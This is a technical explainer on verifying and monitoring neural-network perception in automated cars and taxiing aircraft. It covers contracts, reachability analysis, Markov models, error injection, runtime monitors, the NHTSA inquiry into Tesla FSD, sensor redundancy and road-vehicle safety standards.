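A contract starts from the true state, which is unknown while the car is driving. Miao, Darir and Mitra therefore work backwards from each perception output, estimating the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the real one. If the estimated distance to the car ahead is 20 m and the set runs from 15 to 23 m, the controller responds as if that car were 15 m away.

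They tried this on adaptive cruise control with lane keeping in CARLA, the driving simulator from the stop-sign experiment. One network detected the car ahead, another detected the lane, and a simulated depth camera helped turn their results into distances. To learn the sets of possible states, the researchers trained a third network to give a range of answers instead of one, using about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving.

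The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, for 54 scenarios. All 54 ended safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather did with the learned perception. In the other 45, all in rain and fog, the car left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73%) safe. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe simply by stopping.

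In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state lay outside the estimated set at some point, so the controller guarded against the wrong danger. These scenarios were unevenly distributed across the table below, where each cell covers five scenarios that were unsafe without the correction.

| Steering controller | Still unsafe, left curve | Still unsafe, right curve | Still unsafe, straight |
|---|---|---|---|
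| Pure Pursuit | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Stanley | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified kinematic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three controllers used the same perception and correction. One likely reason for the difference is that each controller steers the car into different positions, and the estimated sets are wrong in only some positions. Conformance measured with one controller may therefore not apply to another.

On held-out data, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If violations were independent, only one 100-frame drive in 10,000 would avoid them all. The 33 successes suggest that violations come in clusters, that the car survives many of them, or both. The safety proof covers neither case, because it requires the set to contain the true state at every step. The 73% success rate also doesn't apply to ordinary bad weather, because the five test conditions were chosen to be extreme.

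### Working backwards from the runway edge

Reachability analysis works backward from a failure to find every state from which the vehicle, under its own controller, will reach that failure within a set time. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) applies it to a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. As in the runway experiment with NASA's SYSAI tool, a network processes images from a wing camera for a simple steering controller. At one of the paper's five runways, failure meant being 10 m or more from the centre line.

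Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the runway edge, negative beyond it. The analysis gives each state a value V(x), the smallest distance to the edge that the aircraft will reach from there. In steps, the calculation is

V(x) = min(l(x), V(next state))

A state x is dangerous if V(x) is zero or less, which means that either the aircraft is already off the runway or the image at x makes the controller steer it into another dangerous state. The calculation works backwards from the end of a ten-second period to its start.

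There are far too many possible images to search, so this method searches the aircraft's possible states instead, which takes only three numbers, plus the time of day and the cloud cover. The simulator X-Plane drew an image for each of about a million sampled states, and the network and controller turned each image into a steering command. A second network then learned V from these commands. The procedure took about 15 hours. Simulating a complete run from each of a million starting states would have taken an estimated 70 days, because every run needs many images.

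In the morning, in one part of the runway, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night it could not detect the marking, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same position. Elsewhere, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because darkness hid the centre line. Overcast skies made little difference, probably because the software averages neighbouring pixels before the network processes the image. From some positions close to the edge, the aircraft could not turn quickly enough, whatever the network's output.

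The results also show that the size of an error is a poor measure of its danger, because a small error near the edge of the runway may not leave time for correction, as a larger one in the middle does. Chakraborty and colleagues used the dangerous images to retrain the network and train a detector that warns of similar ones.

None of this proves that the other states are safe. The values come from a learned approximation that can be wrong between the sampled states, and the images come from a simulator with three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. The method also assumes that the same state and conditions always produce the same image, so it doesn't account for dirt on the lens or another aircraft in view.

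### A Markov model of the taxiing aircraft

Probabilistic models replace the camera and network with a table of how often they are wrong. This table, called a *confusion matrix*, counts how often the network reports each possible class for each true class. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used 11,108 images to build one for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network with the same task as the one in the Cessna. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes, from far left to far right, and its heading into three.

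| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages go into a Markov model, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. At each move, the model draws a reported position and heading from the rows for the true ones. The controller uses these reports to choose whether to go straight, turn left or turn right, and the aircraft moves to its next class. A run fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

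The calculation can be followed by hand for the shortest way off the taxiway. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller turns right if the network reports a central position and a left heading, or a position on the left and a heading that is straight or left. The probability is

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266

The aircraft is now right of centre and heading right. The controller fails to correct this with probability 0.199, and fails again at the far right with probability 0.172. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0091, or about a 0.9% chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves. The route to the left adds less than 0.01%. Continuing the calculation with the published probabilities gives about a 7% chance of leaving the taxiway within nine moves and 21% within 29. The program PRISM does this calculation in a fraction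 of a second, and the size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the network.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the network's errors are independent from one move to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues state two other assumptions, which they leave for future research to relax: the distribution of images stays fixed over time, and the test images are independent samples from it. Even if both hold, errors could persist within a run, for example because the light stays the same. The opposite extreme shows the effect of treating errors as independent. In that case, the model draws the errors only once per run, so the network makes the same mistake each time the aircraft returns to the same position class or heading class.

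| Moves | Off the taxiway, new errors at each move | Off the taxiway, same errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 7% | 4% |
| 29 | 21% | 4% |

Lasting errors are more dangerous than independent ones at first, because the mistake that let the aircraft drift right at the second move often recurs at the third. They are less dangerous later, because in 61% of runs the first reports keep the aircraft straight on the centre line, and since the reports never change, it stays there. Assuming independence therefore makes this aircraft look too safe over a short distance and too dangerous over a long one, so a developer cannot defend the assumption as cautious.

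Real errors lie between these extremes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate TaxiNet matrices for bright and dark scenes. With the aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the network got the state right 964 times in bright scenes and mistook the heading for another class 44 times. In dark scenes the counts were 499 and 621. Considering only these two results, the error rate is 4% in bright scenes, 55% in dark ones and 31% when pooled. An aircraft normally taxis in one kind of light, so the pooled rate describes few real runs. The side marking on the Cessna's runway similarly caused errors in one image after another.

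A developer can make the model more realistic by adding the cause of the errors to its states. For example, the developer could calculate one run in bright light and another in the dark, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Popov and colleagues' road model has a separate state for an overlooked hazard, and the car stays in that state for a random time. Both methods need more data because they divide the same images among more rows.

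The matrix also contains sampling error. None of the 2,101 aircraft heading left was reported as heading right, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole model to account for this, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data. They also could not get the calculation past three moves within two hours.

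### Injecting errors between perception and control

A third approach is to insert chosen errors into a simulation and count the crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) alter the list of objects that perception passes to the controller, so they need no model of the camera or the network. In their simulation, an automated car must cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the automated car looks for a gap between them.

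The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them, all with ordinary sensor noise. They report the effect on crashes as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a crash with injected errors divided by the odds without them. The odds are the number of runs with a crash divided by the number without one. When crashes are rare, an odds ratio of 3 means that crashes are about three times as frequent with injected errors.

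| Injected error | What the controller receives | Odds ratio for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car is missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region | Cars within a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide are missing | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | All cars appear rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A car that isn't there appears | 2.23 |
| Delay | Positions are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
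| Linear drift | Distances to the intersection are wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (could be chance) |

Across all types, the ratio was 3.09, an increase from about 1% of runs to about 4%. The effect varied widely, however. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but rotating it to the left did not raise them. Removing or inventing the first car in the queue made crashes six times as likely, while doing the same with the third car made them less likely. A different street or a different gap between the cars could change the ranking.

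The researchers also varied the probability of an error. At 1% and 5%, crashes were no more frequent than without errors. The odds ratio for a crash was 2.36 at 10%, 3.47 at 25% and 8.53 at 50%. It was 2.34 for intermittent errors, which the program redrew at each control cycle, and 3.86 for permanent ones.

The comparison between intermittent and permanent errors understates how much persistence matters. For a "permanent" error, the program drew once at the start of the run, with the same probabilities of 1 to 50%, so on average only about 18% of these runs contained an error. If the rest crashed as rarely as the runs without injection, roughly one in five of the runs with an error must have crashed. Intermittent errors were much shorter. A control cycle lasts 14.5 milliseconds, so even at 50% the average miss lasts only 29 milliseconds. The experiment therefore covers flickering errors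 and errors that last the entire run, but hardly any of the half-second gaps that are dangerous to the braking car.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that injected errors reduced the smallest distance to another car, which averaged 8.6 m without them. Permanent errors reduced it by 1.73 m. That is hard to explain, because if only 18% of the runs contained an error, those runs would have had to lose 9.5 m each, more than the full 8.6 m. Something else probably differed between the two sets of simulations, which makes comparisons between error types more trustworthy than comparisons with the runs without errors.

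### What each method can claim

| Method | Claim it can support | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | The vehicle stays safe as long as every output meets the contract | The model of the vehicle, and tests of how often outputs meet the contract |
| Reachability analysis | Starting from these states, the controller will cause a failure within a set time | The simulator's images and the accuracy of the calculation |
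| Markov model | The probability of a failure within a given number of moves | The confusion matrix and how long errors last |
| Error injection | The chance of a crash once a given error occurs in a given scenario | The choice of scenario, controller and error |

Only the contract gives a guarantee that covers every sequence of permitted errors, but it doesn't quantify what happens when errors fall outside the contract. Error injection can measure that, but the experimenter chooses how often errors occur, so the resulting crash rate is not a forecast for the road. The Markov model does produce a forecast, but its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about how long errors persist.

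The methods work best together. Suppose tests show that the braking car's perception breaks its contract in one encounter in 1,000. The proof covers the other 999. The developer replays the recorded violations in simulation, keeping their original duration, and finds that 5% of them end in a serious crash. The car therefore has 5 × 10⁻⁵ serious crashes per encounter. With one encounter every 100 hours, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 10⁻⁵ per encounter, so the car's crash rate is five times the limit.

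The developer can now improve the detector or make the controller more tolerant. If the car brakes at a reported distance of 20 m instead of 18 m, the contract can allow two lost frames in a row together with a distance error of 2 m. But the car will also brake more often for pedestrians who were about to step back.

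## Detecting failures in operation and backing up the camera

Perception will sometimes make errors that even a tolerant controller can't handle. A *runtime monitor* checks perception's output during operation and, if it seems unreliable, raises an alarm or starts a fallback such as slowing down. Unlike the correction that Miao and colleagues tried, it usually leaves the output unchanged. A monitor can't rely on the detector's confidence score alone, because neural networks can give wrong answers with high scores, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025).

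| Type of monitor | What it checks | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Brightness, contrast, sharpness, blocked areas | Glare, fog, dirt on the lens | Wrong results on clear images |
| Unfamiliar input | Difference between the image and the training images | New kinds of object, unusual places | Errors on ordinary images |
| Disagreement | Results of two networks or two sensors | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors that both make |
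| Consistency over time | Objects that vanish, jump or change class | Flickering detections | Objects that the detector never finds |
| Danger to the vehicle | Whether the controller is heading for a failure | Errors that the vehicle cannot recover from | Dangers unlike those in its training data |

In Tempe, the system changed its classification of the woman several times within four seconds, so a consistency check could have raised an alarm while there was still time to brake. Neither this check nor a comparison between detectors would have helped in the stop-sign test at 25 mph, where all five detectors missed the sign. A frozen camera image may pass checks for brightness, sharpness and familiarity, but a consistency check can detect that nothing in it moves.

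### Unfamiliar images and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors concerns *out-of-distribution detection*, which flags images that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues object that many unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. A detector trained in summer may easily find a pedestrian in a winter coat, yet miss one in a T-shirt who closely resembles people in its training images. These invented figures cover 10,000 pedestrian encounters:

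| Images | Encounters | Pedestrian found | Pedestrian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Familiar | 9,600 | 9,570 | 30 |

A monitor that perfectly identified unfamiliar encounters would catch only 20 of the 50 misses, and 380 of its 400 alarms would be unnecessary. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to judge monitors by how well they detect incorrect outputs.

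The response to an unfamiliar image still depends on why it is unfamiliar. If a dog crosses the road and the network has no class for dogs, examining the image again will not produce the right class, so the fallback has to work without it. Noise from a defective sensor is easier to handle, because the software may be able to filter it out or switch to a backup sensor.

### A monitor for a taxiing aircraft

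The runway experiments showed that even a wrong output is often harmless. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, therefore trained a monitor to predict danger to the vehicle. They applied reachability analysis to the simulated Cessna on three runways, at two times of day and with two kinds of cloud cover. For each of the 12 combinations, they drew 20,000 images and labelled an image dangerous if the aircraft, starting from the position where the image was taken, would leave the runway within eight seconds. They then trained an image classifier to predict the label from a single image.

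The researchers tested it at 5 p.m., a time missing from the training data, on the three original runways and at two new airports. It recognised between 90% and 97% of the dangerous images. The lowest figures came from San Francisco, one of the new airports.

Gupta and colleagues compared this monitor with two common alternatives. The first flags an image if the network's estimate of the aircraft's position and heading is wrong by more than a threshold. It flagged large errors from which the aircraft recovered and missed small ones that took the aircraft off the runway, and changing the threshold did not solve this. The second, an *ensemble*, is five versions of the network trained from different starting values, and it raises an alarm when their answers vary widely. The five versions agreed on wrong answers in some dangerous positions and disagreed in some harmless ones. The comparison used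 maps of the flagged positions and gave no recall for the alternatives, so the size of the monitor's advantage is unclear.

They also connected the monitor to a fallback that slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image. On one runway, this reduced the share of starting positions that led to failure from 28.2% to 16.9%. This relative reduction of 40% is much smaller than the monitor's recall might suggest, probably in part because stopping from 5 m/s takes 500 flagged images. The monitor was also least reliable near the boundary between safe and dangerous positions, and it did badly on a runway with yellow lines, which none of the training runways had. Some of the failures may have only been delayed, since a slower aircraft may not reach the runway's edge within the few seconds analyzed.

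### Calculating what a monitor is worth

The basic calculation is

residual risk = dangerous misses × share not caught in time

If a car's automatic braking system misses pedestrians in one encounter in 1,000, its miss rate is ten times the target. If there is one encounter every 100 hours and one miss in ten causes serious harm, the car has 10⁻⁶ serious crashes per hour. A monitor that caught 90% of the misses in time would reduce this to the limit of 10⁻⁷.

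False alarms also add risk. The invented figures below assume that one unnecessary braking in a million causes a serious crash, for example because the car behind cannot stop. The last three columns give serious crashes per ten million hours, so the limit is 1.

| Alarm threshold | Misses caught in time | False alarms per hour | Crashes from misses | Crashes from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
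| No monitor | 0% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| High | 70% | 0.01 | 3 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 97% | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 10.3 |

The low-threshold monitor catches the most misses but makes the car slightly more dangerous than no monitor. The medium threshold is the best of the three, but the total is still twice the limit, so the developer also has to improve the detector.

Keeping false alarms this rare is difficult because a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. The taxiing monitor misclassified between 2% and 10% of its test images, counting both false alarms and missed failures. A monitor with error rates like these would have to combine many images before it could safely control the brakes.

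The words "in time" cover the response as well as the alarm. The distance the car needs is

v × (monitor's delay + response time) + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. The table assumes braking at 7 m/s² and a monitor that takes 0.5 seconds. Automatic braking then starts at once, while a driver takes another 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The driver's time is an illustrative value, and a distracted driver may need much longer.

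| Speed | Distance with automatic braking | Distance with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 55 m |
| 110 km/h | 82 m | 158 m |

If fog hides a pedestrian until the car is 40 m away, automatic braking can stop the car from 50 km/h in time, but the driver can't. An alarm raised at that distance would count as correct in an image-by-image test in both cases. A monitor that responds to the fog itself can warn the driver much earlier, before anyone is in the way.

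### The inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone to control steering and speed while the driver supervises. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it added what it calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether this system works in glare, fog and airborne dust.

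NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD began with four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

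Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. Its own analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The Associated Press (2026) made the much stronger claim that these three would not have occurred, which would still leave the other six.

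Nobody can calculate a failure rate from nine crashes and an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, because the distance driven in poor visibility is unknown. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders have even less information, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

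On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis and added six recent incidents that may be related. This is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They cover most of what an outsider would need to judge the monitor:

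| Needed for the calculation | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Distance driven | Miles per month in each driving mode |
| Dangerous misses | Data on each crash, and detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Share caught | Counts of correct and wrong decisions by two versions of the monitor, with their thresholds |
| Time available | Intervals from the first sight of an obscurity to recognition, alert and disengagement |
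| False alarms | Changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and their effect on misses |

The agency also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Drivers can take longer to respond to a less noticeable alert, even if the monitor raises it just as early.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of its answers, including the crash data and the changes to reduce needless braking. Tesla still had to submit the time intervals and the monitor's error counts by 12 August. By late November 2026, there was no public report of a recall or an end to the inquiry.

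Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that the company claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather. The 25-fold figure doesn't separate fog or glare from other conditions.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar in messages to the editor of Electrek, a news site critical of the company's approach. He wrote that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, so cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek replies that such radars are now widely available.

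Whether a second sensor helps depends partly on how the software combines the two sensors' outputs. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and each cause one false alarm in 100 hours, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 hours |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 100 hours |
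| Both sensors report an obstacle | 2 in 1,000 | Almost none |

Musk has a point if the radar often mistakes bridges or drain covers for obstacles and can trigger the brakes by itself, but these are faults of a poor radar and a crude braking rule. Software can also rely on each sensor mainly in the conditions where it works well.

The best field evidence for Tesla's position concerns false alarms. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year inquiry into 695,000 Tesla cars with about 25,900 reported incidents and no crashes. According to The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe*, incidents became less frequent around the time Tesla moved to cameras alone and released two software updates in early 2022. The updates could explain the decline just as well as the removal of radar. Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of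 processing camera signals, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim.

The argument for using several sensors rests mainly on physics. Fog droplets are far smaller than the wavelength of a car's radar, so radar works in fog that a camera can't see through, and sun glare doesn't affect it. The nine crashes happened in conditions where radar should have an advantage, although this doesn't prove that radar would have prevented them. Radar and lidar did not prevent the crash in Tempe. Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) notes that nearly all other companies developing self-driving cars add radar and lidar, but this reflects their engineers' judgement and is not a measurement.

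NHTSA has also requested all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that Tesla's own analysis found that radar detects hazards that cameras miss. The document is not public, and its title is very weak evidence of its contents.

A fair comparison would use camera and radar data recorded on the same drives, in clear air, fog and glare. The evaluator would replay the data with and without the radar and count both missed objects and needless braking. NHTSA's request for tests from before and after the 2021 change might produce something similar. Until then, the physical argument for adding a second kind of sensor for fog and glare seems stronger than the argument that it causes false alarms. A camera-only car at least needs a monitor that reliably recognises fog and glare, and the nine crashes suggest that Tesla's monitor did not.

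### Failures with a shared cause

The figure of one miss in a million requires the two sensors to fail independently. A *common-cause failure* occurs when two supposedly separate channels fail for the same reason. If each channel misses with probability p, and a share β of those misses has a cause that affects both, then

probability that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 10⁻³ and β = 5%, this is 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The pair is about 50 times as likely to fail as it would be if the two failed independently.

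| Share of misses with a common cause | Encounters in which both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

The pair meets the braking car's target of one in 10,000 at 5% but not at 20%. Adding a third channel barely helps if the same cause disables it too.

Engineers look for common causes of failure by listing everything the channels share. Two cameras behind one windscreen share its dirt and glare. A camera and a radar may share a power supply, a clock or a computer. A parked lorry can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. Networks can share training images and labelling mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues add that backup sensors do not solve the problem of familiar objects in unusual forms, such as an overturned truck.

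Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Tesla added object detections from a separate neural network to Smart Summon, a feature that drives a parked car to its owner. A second network can catch mistakes that only the first one makes, but glare may cause both to fail if they process images from the same cameras.

The developer can test a suspected cause by creating it, such as by spraying dirty water on the windscreen, cutting a power supply or shifting a clock, and checking whether both channels fail. To measure β, the developer needs data from ordinary driving, with reliable labels from another source, and counts how many of the encounters missed by the camera were also missed by the radar. If the camera misses one encounter in 1,000, it takes about 100,000 encounters to collect 100 misses. If the radar also missed five of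 these, the estimate of β is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 10%.

The supervising driver also backs up the camera, but fog and glare impair both, so they can fail together. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check the driver's attention. According to the owner's manual, as quoted in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), this check does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses in bright sun, which can also dazzle the cameras facing the road. Version 15 makes the check available more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, but Tesla has also made it less strict in the driving profiles for higher speeds.

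### Stopping a car and landing a drone

If neither the main system nor the backup can be trusted, the vehicle has to reach a safe state without relying on the part that failed. A car can often stop, after which it no longer has to steer around anything.

Where the car stops still matters, because a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it, like the stationary vehicles in the openpilot crashes. It should slow down while it can still find the hard shoulder, and it should never stop on a level crossing. The fallback therefore needs enough perception, perhaps from radar and a stored map, to drive the last few hundred metres.

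A drone can't simply stop. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving to stay in the air. A drone with rotors can hover, but hovering drains the battery and may leave it in the path of other aircraft. Either kind eventually has to land where there are no people. Ferreira and colleagues give emergency landing as an example of a task that requires a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, so the landing may depend on the same kind of perception that has just failed.

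The operator can avoid this by choosing landing sites before the flight, keeping people away from them and guiding the drone there by satellite navigation. The battery then limits how far apart the sites can be. A drone descending at 2 m/s from 120 m takes a minute to land. With a five-minute reserve, it has four minutes to reach the site, enough for 4.8 km at 20 m/s in still air but only 2.4 km against a 10 m/s headwind. If any part of the route is further than that from a cleared site, the drone can't reach one after an alarm there, so the operator has to change the route.

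## Meeting the rules and standards for road vehicles

A developer who has estimated the miss rate, bounded the errors and added a fallback still has to meet the standards and laws for road vehicles. These differ in what they cover and in whether they are mandatory.

| Document | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | Voluntary |
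| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in vehicles, mainly machine learning | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for vehicles without a human driver | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Binding on countries that apply it, expected from January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same subject, for a different group of countries | None until a country puts it into its own law |
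| FMVSS 127 | Automatic emergency braking | US law |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles | EU law |

Carmakers often write the voluntary standards into contracts with suppliers, and after a crash a court may treat these standards as a measure of good practice.

### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262 begins by identifying what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle. The developer rates each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (E0 to E4), and controllability, or how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the integrity level. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

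If a robotaxi fails to brake for a pedestrian, the pedestrian will probably die (S3), and nobody on board can take over (C3). A robotaxi that drives ten hours a day and must brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours faces this situation every ten days, which is roughly E3. The three ratings add up to 9, so the braking function needs level C. In a busy city where the situation arises every hour, exposure rises to E4 and the required level to D.

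The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. For hardware at level D, this includes a calculation showing that random failures violate the safety goal less than once in 10⁸ hours. For software, the evidence consists of reviews, tests traced to requirements, and measurements of how much of the code the tests execute.

A trained detector can meet all these requirements and still be dangerous. If it encounters a pedestrian every 100 hours and misses one in 1,000, it misses 10⁻⁵ pedestrians per hour, a thousand times the limit for hardware failures. These misses don't count towards that limit because no component has broken. Code coverage is just as uninformative, because processing a single image executes nearly every line of a network's code.

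ISO 21448 deals with these missed detections. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires the developer to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. For example, a pedestrian beyond an underpass may be overexposed in the camera image. Once someone has listed this scenario, it is known, and the developer can change the exposure control, add a radar or exclude the underpass from the operational design domain, and then test again. Finding scenarios that nobody has thought of requires exploratory methods such as long road tests and random simulation.

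A manufacturer can show that it meets ISO 21448 with a record of its search for triggering conditions, test results for each condition, and a validation result that meets its own acceptance criterion. The standard does not set a number for that criterion and gives little guidance on how to specify a training set.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is meant to fill that gap. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and covers both insufficient outputs and faults. It concentrates on machine learning in general and doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail, so a team building a pedestrian detector has to work out many of the specifics itself.

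The contents of the August 2024 draft from ISO show the range of work involved. For the braking car, using the figures from earlier examples, it might look like this:

1. *Safety requirements.* "Brake for pedestrians" becomes a requirement on the detector, such as "at 30 km/h on a slippery road, report every pedestrian at least 1.1 m tall and no more than half hidden before the 22 m mark".
2. *Metrics and thresholds.* The developer chooses the miss rate per encounter as the metric and one in 10,000 as the threshold.
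3. *Architecture.* If the camera alone can't reach the threshold, the developer adds a radar or a runtime monitor.
4. *Data.* The developer analyses how gaps in the dataset could cause harm, then sets requirements for it. These might include a minimum number of wheelchair users at night.
5. *Evidence.* Tests cover the network alone and then the integrated system, both virtually and physically.
6. *Operation.* Field data can lead to retraining, after which the developer has to validate the network again and may need a new approval.

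All of this supports an assurance argument. The draft has a section on combining quantitative targets with qualitative arguments, an example argument for supervised learning, and an annex on which parts of ISO 26262 need adapting for machine learning.

The published document defines nine properties for data: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence of datasets, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a proposal to use the same nine across other guidance on AI. Several correspond to problems described earlier. Independence rules out training on one frame and testing on the next, and a dataset recorded only in summer is not representative of a service that runs all year. Temporality presumably concerns whether data are still current, which matters if, for example, electric scooters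 appear in a city after the recordings were made.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. ISO marked it "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication. ISO's record lists two preliminary projects to replace it, 8800-1 and 8800-2, as abandoned. The 2024 edition is therefore still the one to use, but a developer who builds a multi-year process around its clause numbers will probably have to redo some paperwork.

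### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It requires a complete safety case and provides a very long list of topics and known pitfalls the case must consider. The developer must address each applicable one or explain why it does not matter. For perception, this helps counter a common weakness in safety arguments, where writers give good evidence about the hazards they thought of and omit the rest.

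UL 4600 also requires an assessment by someone independent of the developer, and measurements in service that show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. If the case assumes that the camera misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000, but the fleet's records suggest it misses one in 300, the case is wrong even if no one has been hurt. The standard does not set a tolerable miss rate or prescribe road tests, so a developer can still write a thorough safety case for a poor target.

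### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the same rules for self-driving cars under two treaties, because its members belong to different ones. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 agreement. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers can sell a vehicle made in one member country of the 1958 agreement in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement does not provide for this mutual recognition.

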